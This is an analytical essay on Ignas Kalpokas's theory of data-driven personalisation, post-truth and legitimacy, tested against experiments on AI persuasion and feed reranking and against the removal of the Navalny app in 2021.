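# Ignas Kalpokas on AI, Personalisation and the Future of Democracy

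## Kalpokas's work and what he means by personalisation

Ignas Kalpokas is a political and media theorist at Vytautas Magnus University in Lithuania. He writes about what happens to politics when companies record much of daily life as data and use it to predict what people will do. His central concept is personalisation, which means tailoring what a person sees to predictions from data about that person and people like them. He argues that personalisation changes how people form opinions, how politicians compete and who holds political power, mostly without anyone giving an order.

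Kalpokas completed his doctorate in politics at the University of Nottingham in 2015 and began teaching at LCC International University in Lithuania in January 2016, according to LCC's *Ignas Kalpokas to Present His Book* (2020). In a 2019 author's note, he listed one of his three research themes as the tension between "constituent" and "constituted" powers, roughly the people's power to found a political order and the powers that exist under it. By February 2020, he had replaced this theme with "the ontology of digitized existence".

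Kalpokas's *A Political Theory of Post-Truth* (2019) describes a condition in which speakers and audiences stop caring whether a claim is true. *Algorithmic Governance* (October 2019) is about how software that sorts, ranks and predicts steers behaviour. He wrote much of *Malleable, Digital, and Posthuman* (2021) during the pandemic lockdowns, and it extends the argument to people's surroundings, sense of self and politics. He then wrote a book on deepfakes with Julija Kalpokienė, which covers their uses in film, advertising and painting as well as their threats. His *Technological Governance and Escapism in Times of Accelerated Change* (2024) is about escapist ways of coping with technological change. *Societies at an AI Crossroads* (2025), also written with Kalpokienė, attacks the idea that technology has only one possible future.

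These are works of theory that Kalpokas builds largely from other scholars' concepts and findings, so a reader who wants to know whether the steering works as described will usually have to look elsewhere for measurements. Aistis Žekevičius reviewed *Algorithmic Governance* in Lithuanian in *Posthumanistinis etiudas apie algoritminį valdymą* (2021). He often found it hard to tell where Kalpokas's view differs from those of the scholars Kalpokas quotes, though he allowed that this might be a matter of style.

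### The personalisation loop

The process begins when phones, sensors and online platforms record people's ordinary activity, such as where they go, what they open and how long they stay. Storage is cheap enough that companies keep even trivial details. People hand over some of this data knowingly, for example by posting a photograph, but posting also produces data about the time, place and device, whatever the photograph shows. In the chapter *Data* (2019), Kalpokas adds that self-tracking and internet-connected appliances collect data about the body and the home, and he concludes that there is no longer any "outside" to commercial data. This claim is stronger than he needs, because the rest of the loop requires a great deal of data about a person but not all of it.

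A model then compares one person's record with the records of many others, because a single record predicts little by itself. If most people who read the same articles and keep the same hours as that person also responded to a certain advertisement, the software can predict that this person will too, even if nobody knows why. Kalpokas takes this point about relying on correlation rather than cause from the political theorist David Chandler. In *Algorithmic Governance*, Kalpokas concludes that those who use such systems come to treat the data footprint as if it were the person.

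He contrasts this with an older way of selling audiences. In 1981 the media scholar Dallas Smythe described how broadcasters sold viewers to advertisers in bulk, by the number watching at a given hour. Today, Kalpokas writes, advertisers buy access to particular users for their personal characteristics, often through automated auctions, and the trade is continuous because the data collection is. Users are singled out as individuals, although they can be known only through the crowd.

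Kalpokas reaches his definition of personalisation in the third step. Software developers release a "beta" version of a program so that users can try it under real conditions and find the faults before the design is final. Personalisation reverses this. Kalpokas wrote in 2021 that it ultimately means "users have their environments pre-tested in advance by data-based models of themselves". Before a news feed loads, for example, ranking software has scored thousands of possible items against a model of the reader and put those most likely to succeed at the top. In a sense, a statistical stand-in for the reader has already tried out and approved the page.

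*Pixelated Person*, an essay on algorithmic personalisation, describes the same practice but focuses on "the pre-selection and pre-emption of individual choices" by whoever holds the data and the profiling technology. Kalpokas's definition puts less emphasis on the people doing the selecting and more on the double that does the testing. This difference matters for the later question of whom to blame.

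Finally the reader clicks, lingers or leaves, and the response goes back into the data. People therefore produce value twice, first as sources of data and then as buyers or voters whose behaviour the data helped to steer. Kalpokas gives a political example in *Joy to the World* (2019). A campaign puts out a story about the state of the country and watches in real time how different parts of its audience react. If one group doesn't respond well, the campaign changes the story for that group, while everyone else still receives the main version or another variant.

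The campaign in this example adjusts its message to segments of the electorate, while the 2021 definition concerns a much more detailed model of one person. Evidence that campaigns tailor messages to segments doesn't show that they can model individuals. Kalpokas also doesn't think the loop makes people fully predictable. He expects neither stability nor predictable change, because users and their surroundings keep altering each other. He calls the result a "permanently beta" life, in which the self is being tested as much as the feed.

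### Law and code

A public authority adopts, publishes and enforces a law, and citizens can read it, dispute its meaning in court, campaign for its repeal, or break it and take the consequences. Software steers people by arranging their choices. Kalpokas (2019) makes this comparison in *The Code That Is Law*, a chapter of *Algorithmic Governance*, where he argues that people's decisions and actions have to conform to "digitally coded affordances", the actions that a design makes possible. For example, if a social network has no button for disagreement, no rule against disagreeing is needed.

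Kalpokas finds that algorithmic governance differs from law in its power and reach, its opacity, the interests it serves and its general way of working. He argues that law deals mainly with the important transactions and conditions of life, while algorithmic governance works on small things, minute by minute, chiefly by directing attention. The algorithms are usually a company's property, so an outsider can observe the inputs and outputs but not the analysis in between. Legislatures at least claim to act for the public, whereas platforms arrange choices for profit, and Kalpokas describes the whole development as a move from public to private regulation.

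That last contrast is less secure than the others. The legal scholar Karen Yeung, whose work Kalpokas draws on, gives examples of regulation by design that are not especially private, such as ignition locks that keep a car from starting until its occupants fasten their seat belts, and software that helps enforcement officials pick targets for inspection. Governments can write their rules into code too. But there is still a difference in what people can contest. They can dispute the text of a statute, even an unjust one, whereas someone looking at a ranked page sees the ranking but not the rule that produced it or what the rule pushed out of sight.

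### Hypernudge and pleasure

Yeung also supplied the term for the kind of steering Kalpokas has in mind, the "hypernudge". A nudge, as the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defined it in 2008, is a feature of the setting in which people choose that alters their behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". Their stock example is a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake, an arrangement that is the same for every customer. Yeung's *‘Hypernudge’* (2016) describes a nudge that data analysis continually adjusts to the individual.

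Yeung explains the difference with two ways of influencing a driver. A speed hump slows every vehicle alike, ambulances included. Google Maps suggests a route, and if the driver ignores the suggestion it works out a new one from the car's position and the live traffic. Neither compels anyone. But the second keeps adapting, and Yeung identifies three channels through which it does so:

- The system changes what this individual sees in response to what the individual has just done.
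- It sends data back to the designer, who can store them and put them to other uses.
- It adjusts what the individual sees in light of trends across the whole population.

A speed hump affects a car or two at a time, whereas one change to Facebook's software can reach millions of people at once. Yeung cites the experiment in which Facebook altered the News Feeds of nearly 700,000 users, without notifying them, to test whether the emotions they saw affected what they posted. The experiment is good evidence of reach and secrecy, but much weaker evidence of political influence, because changing the mood of a post is very different from changing a vote.

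Kalpokas stretches the concept. For him, algorithmic governance ranges from nudging people towards a chosen outcome to what the publisher's summary of his book calls "outright structuration of behaviour through digital architecture". The far end of that range is no longer nudging in Thaler and Sunstein's sense, because a nudge leaves other options open, as a map does for a driver. Whether a given platform is closer to nudging people or to restricting their options has to be judged case by case, and Kalpokas's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse the two.

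Kalpokas himself adds an explanation of why people put up with it. A platform can't punish users for closing the app, as a state can fine citizens for ignoring a law, and it competes for their time with every other platform, game and film. It can steer people only while they keep using it, so it has to please them, and the data that predict their behaviour also help to predict what they will enjoy. In a passage that Žekevičius quotes, *Algorithmic Governance* describes the aim as "an intuitive choice pattern" that guides people's attention in predictable directions, which they already associate with pleasure or can be led to associate with it. Žekevičius thought this was perhaps the strongest and most original part of the book.

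Kalpokas finds support in the media critic Neil Postman, who argued in the 1980s that George Orwell's world of open control was less of a danger than Aldous Huxley's, where people are too entertained to object. Kalpokas observes in *Joy to the World* that political news now has to compete with games, messages and celebrity gossip. People repeat what has pleased them, so a voter who enjoys having an existing belief confirmed will go back to the source that confirmed it.

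The claim that steering works through pleasure faces a difficulty, because much of what holds attention online is infuriating, and a reader who keeps scrolling in anger is not obviously enjoying it. Kalpokas can reply that outrage has its own satisfactions, such as confirming one's prejudices, and much of his argument does rest on affect, the immediate felt reaction that comes before conscious judgement. That reply seems right up to a point. But if pleasure covers every reaction strong enough to keep someone looking, the claim comes close to meaning that steering works through whatever holds attention, and it would be hard to say what observation could count against it.

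### People, code and devices

Kalpokas locates agency, the capacity to make things happen, in combinations of people, code and devices, even when software arranges the choices and pleasure keeps people choosing. A viral post, for example, needs an author, a ranking system, a few million phones and a receptive public. In *Agency and the Posthuman Shape of Law* (2019) he argues that humans can no longer claim a privileged place as the ones who act, but that algorithms are not the "unconditional masters" of human life either.

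Kalpokas's posthumanism is the view that humans act as parts of networks with technology and nature, rather than as separate, self-sufficient agents. He had already written of a "posthuman turn in politics" in *Affective Encounters of the Algorithmic Kind* (2019), and the lockdown of spring 2020 gave him an example at home. He spent it in the Lithuanian village of Lakštučiai, teaching online while looking after three small children. He depended on the internet connection for both work and food, and he watched frost destroy what people had planted, so both technology and nature shaped his daily life.

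In 2019 he called such combinations "assemblages", the usual term among posthumanist scholars, but by 2021 he was calling them "agglomerations". He reasons that an assemblage suggests somebody assembled it, or at least meant to, whereas an agglomeration can form spontaneously as its parts shape one another. He counts humans, code, data, devices, networks, the natural environment, and even ideas and identities among the parts. He may be objecting more to the everyday sense of "assemblage" than to the theory behind it. Critical Posthumanism, a reference site for the field, describes the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad's view that agency arises within a relationship and does not pass from one ready-made thing to another. That view already leaves little room for an assembler.

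The new word also has a drawback. Yeung defines hypernudges as deliberate attempts to influence decisions, mostly in a company's commercial interest, and an account that plays down intention may obscure the company's role. Perhaps both descriptions can hold, since a firm designs its ranking system on purpose but nobody designs the wider interaction of users, rivals, phones and events. Posthumanists commonly insist that rethinking agency does not cancel human responsibility. Kalpokas has to say the same if he wants to criticise platforms, as he clearly does. He ends *Algorithmic Governance* by calling for resistance through universal love for people and their surroundings, and for algorithms written in that spirit. Žekevičius doubted that private companies would be interested and suggested approaching the Vatican.

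Kalpokas disagrees with Yeung more deeply about what people stand to lose. Yeung makes the liberal criticism that people have a right to decide by reasoning, and that a technique that bypasses their reasoning disrespects that right. Kalpokas thinks such self-mastery was always an illusion, so digital technology has eroded only that illusion. He borrows Yeung's account of the mechanism but cannot simply adopt the criticism. If no one was ever the sole author of their choices, the fact that something shaped a choice is not in itself an objection to it, and the case against personalisation has to rest on some other standard.

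### What democracy requires

Democracy, as ordinarily understood, requires citizens to form their opinions at least partly in common discussion, where they meet the same questions and have to defend their answers to people who disagree. It also requires real participation, meaning that what citizens say and how they vote can change what happens. Finally, it requires that those who hold power answer for its use to the people subject to it, and that they can lose it.

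## How personalised and AI-generated content changes public opinion

In *Joy to the World*, Kalpokas argues that personalisation damages shared discussion because it gives politicians the means and a motive to tell different groups different things. He says people receive far more information than they can think through, so they quickly sort it into what they like and what they don't, and often fall back on the opinions of their own group. A politician has only a moment to win them over, and a claim that pleases them has the best chance. Kalpokas cites research finding that political Facebook posts with emotional content drew more likes and comments.

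Politicians have always guessed at what would please their audience, but with data from the personalisation loop they know beforehand which hopes, fears and stereotypes a claim should confirm. This knowledge is more useful to a politician who doesn't care about the facts, because he can make up whatever statement fits the audience, while one who does care can only choose among true statements.

The pleasing claims also have to fit into a story that explains how things came to be as they are and what should happen next. Kalpokas concludes that once campaigns adjust the story for each part of the audience, people end up with different accounts of the same events and no longer have to defend their own to others discussing the same thing. He thinks this calls into question the idea of a public sphere, the shared space where citizens discuss matters of common concern.

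That last step is the weakest, because different messages produce different accounts of the world only if people seldom hear the other versions. A voter with a cousin in another city, or a journalist who collects campaign advertisements, can compare them. Kalpokas assumes that people mostly stay in networks of the like-minded, but he doesn't measure whether they do. Some of his evidence for the power of feeling is also weak. He cites an estimate that emotions and other unconscious processes make up about 98 per cent of brain activity, but even if that is correct, we can infer very little from it about how anyone chooses a party.

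### Post-truth and affiliative truth

Kalpokas defines post-truth as the "progressive erasure of the truth/falsehood distinction", both in making statements and in deciding which ones to accept. This differs from lying, because the truth still matters to a liar. A minister who hides a budget deficit, for example, knows the real figure and needs the public to believe another one. A post-truth speaker gives whatever figure suits the audience and doesn't much care if someone looks it up.

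He also rejects an account by the philosopher Lee McIntyre, whose *Post-Truth* (2018) he quotes as suggesting that "the crowd's reaction actually does change the facts about a lie". Kalpokas replies that it would be madness to expect this. He argues that nobody thinks the facts will change, and that the public simply prefers one set of claims to another. He still relies on McIntyre elsewhere, for instance on how people who mix only with the like-minded come to think that nearly everybody agrees with them.

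According to Kalpokas, an outlandish claim can work as a signal even to people who don't believe it. A voter who doubts that a candidate will close every border crossing within a day may still learn that the candidate is serious about immigration. Kalpokas even suggests that the post-truth politician is in a way the most truthful of all, since the boasting is only a more dramatic version of what voters do in job interviews. If he is right, correcting the claim may not reduce the politician's support much, because voters can still take the claim as a sign of what the politician cares about.

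Kalpokas takes the term "affiliative truth" from the anthropologist Carole McGranahan. It means a claim that people accept or reject because of the group it aligns them with, regardless of the evidence. Such a claim quickly divides its audience into fans and haters. Siding with one group also means siding against another, so he expects these groups to be less open to negotiation than groups that form around information or meetings in person.

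### An invented example: the fuel tax

In this invented example, a campaign wants to turn voters against a government's new fuel tax. Message A says the tax has made fuel so expensive that ordinary people have had to give up driving. Message B says the tax is so low that nobody drives any less and the air is as dirty as before. The campaign picks 2,000 people from each of three groups, shows A to a random half of each group and B to the other half, and counts how many sign a petition against the tax.

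| Group | Signed after message A | Signed after message B | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rural commuters | 9% | 3% | A |
| Young city residents | 2% | 7% | B |
| Pensioners | 5% | 4% | A |

In A/B testing, chance decides which of two messages each person in a group sees. The two halves of the group should therefore be alike in everything else, and a large enough difference in response, such as the number of signatures, must come from the message. *Reimagining Political Competition for the Age of Data and Algorithm* (Kalpokas and Kalpokienė, 2021) describes how platforms run such tests on their own code and design, and also let clients test messages on many audiences at once, down to small changes of wording and colour.

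If the three groups are of equal size and the campaign has to send everyone the same message, it will choose A, which gets an average of 5.3 per cent to sign. If it sends each group the message that works best for that group, the average rises to 7 per cent. The extra 1.7 points are enough reason to send different messages, even if nobody at the campaign wants a divided electorate. But commuters and pensioners now hear that the tax has forced people off the road, while young city residents hear that it has changed nothing. Some sign the petition because they want the tax cut, and others sign the same petition because they want it raised.

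The example also shows how little such a test can establish. With 1,000 people per message, the one-point difference among pensioners could easily be chance. The test compares the messages only with each other, so the campaign doesn't know how many people would have signed without seeing a message. And 91 per cent of the rural commuters who saw the best message for their group ignored it.

### From selecting content to making it

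Somebody still had to write both fuel-tax messages. Generative AI can write a new version for each person, whereas earlier systems could only choose among existing ones. Kalpokas (2020) discussed this possibility before chatbots became common, in *Problematising reality*, an article on synthetic media, meaning text, images, sound or video that AI generates or alters. The article covers deepfakes, virtual reality and "virtual influencers", computer-generated personalities with followers on social media.

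Kalpokas describes deepfakes as the work of two competing algorithms. One produces an artificial image or recording, the other looks for faults in it, and the first improves its work until neither can make further progress. Because the process is automatic, amateurs can use it. He therefore thought an excess of fakes made by many people was more likely than a monopoly held by a few powerful actors. A fake video could smear a candidate before an election, and a guilty politician could dismiss a genuine recording as fake. People who can't tell real recordings from fake ones would then rely on the opinions they already had.

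Virtual influencers are closer to Kalpokas's theory of personalisation. Their makers build a personality from market research, choose its age, gender and voice to suit the audience, and adjust it as the audience reacts. Kalpokas expected that AI would eventually generate such figures automatically and interactively. But he was fairly cautious about their power, and thought that for some years they would mostly strengthen existing campaigns.

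He was less cautious about the combined effect. He foresaw software that alters parts of a news broadcast in real time to show each viewer a different product, and "personalised experience cocoons" in which people no longer share reality as a point of reference. In *Malleable, Digital, and Posthuman*, however, Kalpokas describes the present environment as "not atomisation but clusterisation". This matters for politics because people in a cluster can still talk to one another and organise, which people in private realities could hardly do. Clusters also fit his account of the loop better, since software predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of similar people.

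Kalpokas ends the article by suggesting that a thing's reality to a person is proportional to the affect it exerts on them. He concedes that this may look highly relativist. The proposal is hard to accept because it would make a convincing deepfake of a bribe as real to an outraged viewer as an actual bribe, and citizens who want to remove corrupt officials need to tell the two apart.

In later co-authored work, Kalpokas is less alarmed about the technology itself. According to the publisher's description, *Deepfakes* (Kalpokas and Kalpokienė, 2022) offers a "multi-sided picture" in contrast to "the usual threat narrative", and assesses the dangers in light of existing and forthcoming law. Kalpokas, Šalaševičiūtė and Lipskė (2024) treat harmful synthetic content as a symptom of deeper cultural trends, which implies that better detection software would leave much of the problem in place.

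In *Generative AI and Democracy*, a report for the Council of Europe, Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues (2026) note that generative AI makes it much easier to adapt content to an individual's characteristics, which they count among its differences from older recommender systems. They find that established parties in Germany and the Netherlands still use it rather experimentally, while extreme, smaller and poorer parties use it strategically. This is evidence that parties make campaign content with AI, but not that they write a separate message for every voter.

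### Can a targeted voter refuse?

Kalpokas makes his strongest claim about persuasion in the 2021 article with Kalpokienė. They describe how algorithms learn people's personalities and political leanings and tailor messages to them, and conclude that the people targeted "just cannot fail to choose the outcome put forward to them".

The claim that a campaign's targets are unable to refuse can't be right as it stands. If two rival campaigns target the same voter, at least one has to fail. The article also describes constant A/B testing, but a campaign whose targets couldn't refuse would have nothing to test. The claim also conflicts with Kalpokas's view, in his book of the same year, that "predictable change" is lacking. Perhaps he means that software can steer a single click but not a whole society. Even so, people who are very likely to click can still refuse, and a vote is much harder to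 move than a click.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much conversations with AI change political opinions. They had 76,977 adults in Britain each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. In some conversations, the model received the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. For others, the researchers trained models on this information and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party.

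Knowing about the participant added 0.43 points to the model's persuasive effect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method of personalisation added more than one point. Other changes did much more:

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
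| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word text (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o with different later training | 3.50 |

The personalisation figure needs careful interpretation. Platforms know far more about people's behaviour than the nine facts and short explanation used here. The researchers also assigned the issues, whereas a real campaign can talk to one voter about rents and another about crime. Even the "unpersonalised" conversations involved some tailoring, because a chatbot that knows nothing about someone beforehand still answers their objections. The figure therefore measures what advance knowledge adds to a conversation, not how much targeting adds to an advertisement that people can't reply to. Still, the findings give no sign that personalisation makes persuasion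 anything close to inevitable.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. Yet 52 per cent of the people who initially opposed the position still did not support it after talking with the AI. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The conversations had a median length of 14 minutes, and the survey participants had agreed to hold them. Few voters are likely to give a campaign that much time.

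These experiments also bear on post-truth. In both, the most persuasive models made the most fact-checkable claims. In the 2025 experiments, telling models to appeal to the participant's moral values or to use "deep canvassing" (listening and exchanging personal stories) worked less well than simply telling them to be persuasive. The strong response to what looks like evidence suggests that people do care whether claims are true. But accuracy did not help much. In 2026, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up.

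So the problem may be less that people don't care about the truth than that they find it hard to check. Kalpokas has himself moved towards this view. In 2019 he called post-truth "the key paradigm of today", but *Ways That We Are Wrong* (Kalpokas, Lašas and Grišinas, 2026) proposes that, rather than a literal era of post-truth, we speak of a period of "informational vulnerability", a term that fits the experiments better.

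### Feeds and feelings

Affiliative truth concerns feelings about groups, so a field experiment on the social network X may be closer to what Kalpokas has in mind than conversations about policy. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) studied 1,256 American users over ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. They installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds without the company's help. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and the extension acted on posts that expressed at least four of them.

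After three days with unchanged feeds, some participants saw fewer of these posts and others saw more, each compared with a control group. In the first version of the paper, Piccardi and colleagues report that feelings towards the other party became 2.11 degrees warmer with fewer such posts and 2.48 degrees colder with more, on a thermometer scale from 0 to 100. They estimate that partisan hostility in the United States took about three years to change by as much. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

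A two-point change is small, but it took only a week of reordering posts and no argument. It supports Kalpokas's view that the arrangement of content can affect people's feelings without their noticing. It doesn't show that personalisation was responsible, because the extension applied the same rule to everyone. Earlier results are also a reason for caution, as Piccardi and colleagues note that large studies on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no effect on polarisation when researchers ordered posts by time or changed how much people saw from their own side. The hostile posts on X drew no more engagement than milder political ones, which is some evidence against the idea that competition for attention favours the most inflammatory claims.

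### What survives if personalisation persuades only weakly

The evidence does not support the claim that data give campaigns control over voters' choices. Campaigns also seem to have less reason than Kalpokas supposed to tell different voters different stories, because they can persuade more effectively by giving everyone the same fact-filled argument than by tailoring it. But generative AI makes tailoring so cheap that even a gain of half a point may be worthwhile, and campaigns want donations, signatures and turnout as well as changed minds.

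Kalpokas's argument about the public sphere depends less on persuasion than he thought. A commuter who already disliked the fuel tax can pick up a false belief about what it has done without changing sides. But the argument holds only if people notice and remember their own version and rarely see the others. The experiments measured neither condition, so the splintering of the public sphere remains a plausible danger. To test it, researchers would have to compare what different citizens actually see and know.

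The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a similar worry in *#Republic* (2017). He argued that democracy needs people to come across topics and views they haven't chosen in advance, as someone walking through a public square may come upon a protest. He also thought it needs most citizens to share some experiences, so that they have something in common to talk about. Kalpokas and Kalpokienė cite the book only on how campaigns target voters by the issues they care about.

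Sunstein and Kalpokas differ over what unplanned encounters with opposing views can do. Sunstein worries mainly about people filtering out what they don't want to hear, so he hopes to expose them to some of it. If affiliative truth works as Kalpokas describes, a reader who meets an opposing claim may reject it just because of who is making it. The evidence is mixed, as Piccardi and colleagues cite one field experiment in which more content from the other party reduced polarisation and another in which it increased it. Their own results suggest that the hostility of the posts matters.

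If Kalpokas is right about synthetic media, shared experience is harder to restore, because two people could watch the same broadcast and see different things in it. Sunstein's argument also provides a standard Kalpokas lacks for criticising personalisation, one that doesn't depend on anyone being the sole author of their choices. If what matters is what citizens have in common, giving voters incompatible accounts of a tax can be wrong even if none of them changes sides.

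## Participation, political leadership and legitimacy

Even if tailored messages seldom change votes, politicians may come to depend on the companies that tailor and deliver them. Kalpokas and Kalpokienė argue in their 2021 article on political competition that politicians are losing agency to "data intermediaries", the platforms and analytics firms that stand between politicians and voters and predict how voters will react.

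### From attention to dependence

The argument starts from the scarcity of attention, which means a campaign has to get noticed before it can do anything else. Attention also attracts more attention, much as tourists visit a place because millions of others do, so a campaign that starts badly keeps falling further behind. Many people also no longer look for news, because they assume that anything important will reach them through friends and feeds.

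Since a slow start is so damaging, a campaign needs to know in advance what will catch people's attention. Kalpokas and Kalpokienė cite research by Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, who used Facebook likes to infer people's personality, political views and sexual orientation. They also describe sentiment analysis, in which software estimates from people's writing how they feel about a subject.

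Prediction on this scale takes more data and skill than a party usually has, so parties hire intermediaries to supply them. Voters who are used to personalised feeds also come to expect personalised politics, which makes it harder for any party to do without prediction. Kalpokas and Kalpokienė conclude that the intermediaries are "increasingly the ones who call the shots in political competition".

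It is plausible that parties depend on these intermediaries, but that does not by itself show that the intermediaries help decide what politics is about. Parties have long depended on printers and broadcasters without letting them write their manifestos. The intermediaries gain that role only if their predictions influence what a party stands for, as well as how it presents itself.

Kalpokas and Kalpokienė supply this step by arguing that parties used to start from their positions and look for ways to promote them, but now start from what an audience expects and feels and construct their content to match. In the fuel-tax example, the campaign already opposed the tax and tested ways of saying so. A campaign working in the new way would first find out which grievance gets the strongest reaction, and only then choose fuel as its issue. An analytics firm that measured reactions to fuel prices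 but not to hospital waiting times would have helped to choose the subject of the election. Because people react to what a campaign has just shown them, the campaign also partly creates the public demand that it follows.

Kalpokas and Kalpokienė give no example of a party that acquired a policy this way. The reversal is easy to believe for slogans and the choice of which issues to stress, but harder for whole programmes, because party members, donors and coalition partners also have a say in those.

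### Leaders as mouthpieces

The reversal also makes the leader a mouthpiece of the audience, which Kalpokas and Kalpokienė call "ventriloquism". They take a related term, "metapopulism", from M. Hauser's work on Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin. An ordinary populist claims to speak for the people against an elite, whereas a metapopulist leader is "an empty set", someone to whom nobody can attribute any beliefs, values or feelings, so people see their own in the leader.

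Kalpokas also discusses ventriloquism in *The Malleable Political* (2021), a chapter of *Malleable, Digital, and Posthuman*. In its description of the book, the publisher calls political leadership "open to relentless beta testing", which suggests that campaigns try out different versions of a leader.

When a leader voices what the audience feels, the audience hasn't told the leader anything. An intermediary has interpreted its reactions, and the audience never sees the interpretation. This is a problem, though it may not sound like one because we expect representatives to speak for the people they represent.

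The idea of the leader as a blank screen also fits badly with Kalpokas's view that an outlandish claim shows voters where a candidate stands, because a leader who is an "empty set" has no position to show. Trump has at least one long-held position, since he has complained about America's trading partners since the 1980s. Perhaps supporters agree on a few things that a leader plainly wants and fill in the rest for themselves.

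In *Joy to the World*, Kalpokas also compares political support to fandom, in which fans help make the thing they admire. People who invent nicknames for a candidate and circulate jokes about the opponent are knowingly taking part in the campaign, not just projecting their feelings onto a screen.

### Is a measured citizen taking part?

Most of the people whose reactions a campaign measures do much less than these fans. Kalpokas nevertheless defends measurement in the same article. He thinks one could reasonably say that steering based on the data closely reflects people's lives, perhaps before they understand those lives themselves, because the data come from what they do every day. He also allows that a politics centred on individual feelings can bring out neglected points of view. For example, someone who cares for a sick parent may read about care costs every night. A campaign could learn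 from the data that this issue matters to her, even if she never writes to a politician and doesn't vote.

The usual ways of taking part are different. A voter knows she is voting, her ballot counts as much as anyone else's, and the result can remove a government. People who deliberate give reasons, and they can object to how the question is put. Answering a poll is a more modest act, but the respondent knows somebody is asking and can refuse. A good pollster also tries to make the answers represent everyone. *July 2026 Methodology* (2026), from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, explains how the centre weights its respondents to match census data and the 2024 presidential result, and where to find the complete questions and results.

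When a platform measures people's reactions, they often don't know which ones matter. Heavy users leave more data than light ones, and nobody is required to correct for the difference. The reactions are also ambiguous. A commuter who watches a video about the fuel tax twice may be angry about the tax or about the video, and she has no chance to explain which.

Measuring citizens gives politicians useful information about them, but it isn't participation. A citizen participates when she means to express something, for instance by signing a petition. A campaign that measures her reactions mainly learns what will move her, which may be quite different from what she wants a government to do.

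### Digital voids and the Navalny app

Platforms also affect politics through what they leave out. A "digital void" is an absence that a platform creates by choosing to remove, hide or not show something. Kalpokas and Kalpokienė take the idea from B. N. Jacobsen, who wrote about how Facebook avoids showing users memories that might hurt them.

Their political example comes from September 2021, when Apple and Google removed an app from their stores as Russia's parliamentary election began. The app belonged to the movement of Alexei Navalny, the jailed opposition leader, and told users which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. Tactical voting works only if opposition voters settle on the same candidate, so the removal could weaken the opposition without changing anyone's opinion of the government.

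This is better evidence of the intermediaries' power than anything about persuasion in the article. But it has little to do with personalisation, because the companies didn't need to predict anything about individual voters to take the app away from all of them.

It also complicates Kalpokas's view that regulation is moving from public to private hands. The Russian government had demanded the removal and threatened the companies with fines, so the state was using private control of the app stores for its own purposes. Kalpokas and Kalpokienė do warn that governments can pass laws aimed at the opposition's content, or ask a platform to remove lawful posts under its own rules, which amounts to censorship without a public order.

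People around the world noticed the void in Navalny's case because he was famous. Most voids are harder to detect, because people can object to a misleading post but don't know about a post that never reached them. Kalpokas and Kalpokienė add that even when a platform removes people's own content, they often never learn why.

### Who decides, who can check and who answers

Legitimacy is the quality that makes political power rightful, either in the eyes of those subject to it or by a stated standard. In *Joy to the World*, Kalpokas asks three questions about campaigns that rely on analysis they can't inspect:

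- Who decides? Politicians still choose what to say, but they rely on information whose origin they don't fully understand. The real decision may lie with the company that owns the code.
- Who can check? If the analysis is secret, neither the public nor the politicians can verify the information behind a decision.
- Who answers for errors? Kalpokas includes wider damage, such as the spread of post-truth, as well as ordinary mismanagement.

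A candidate who publishes a false advertisement on a consultant's advice is still responsible for it, and voters can punish the candidate, but they can't vote out the consultant or the platform. Responsibility for the wider damage is harder to assign, because each politician can blame the competition. Kalpokas thinks that once one politician profits from post-truth, it becomes irrational for the others not to follow.

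*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), a philosophical article on rule by algorithm, argues that the usual standards of legitimacy apply with less force to algorithmic systems, because these systems don't seem to be subject to them in the way human rulers are. That seems a good reason to put Kalpokas's questions to the companies and campaigns that use the software.

### Prediction and common agreement

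In *Dis-imagining Rights, Legitimacy, and the Foundations of Politics*, a chapter of *Algorithmic Governance*, Kalpokas (2019) extends the problem from campaigns to government. According to Žekevičius's review, he doubts that law as traditionally understood can regulate algorithmic governance. Crime prevention by algorithm often conflicts with the presumption of innocence, and people in personalised surroundings find it harder to agree as a community.

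The presumption of innocence requires the state to treat people as innocent until it proves that they have committed a crime, but prediction allows the police to act on what someone might do. In *Applying the Presumption of Innocence to Policing with AI*, Blount shows that predictive policing relies on past arrest records, which generally omit whether the charges ended in conviction, acquittal or dismissal. The police may therefore treat someone as a risk because of an accusation that a court has cleared them of.

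Taylor (2018), in *On the presumption of innocence in data-driven government*, thinks the principle is of limited use against such unfairness. Profiling sorts people into groups using data that have passed through a long chain of companies, and it can disadvantage people who haven't been accused of anything. This supports Kalpokas's doubts about existing law, but it also suggests that the presumption of innocence is the wrong remedy, especially for political campaigns, which don't put anyone on trial.

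His point about agreement matters more for elections. Losers can accept a result more easily if they know what the election was about. Suppose a party wins by telling commuters that the fuel tax is too high and city residents that it is too low. It could then claim a mandate to cut the tax or to raise it, and either choice would betray some of its voters. Parties have always united people with incompatible hopes, but when they had to make their promises in public, opponents could point out the contradiction before the vote. How much harder it has become to do this depends on how separate people's surroundings are.

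### Haven't parties always had pollsters?

Parties used polls and focus groups to choose their messages long before social media. They also kept their own polls secret, so it isn't fair to judge a modern campaign by the openness of a published AP-NORC survey. Kalpokas and Kalpokienė can reply that software now tests and delivers messages almost instantly and on a far larger scale. This change is real, but it is mostly one of degree.

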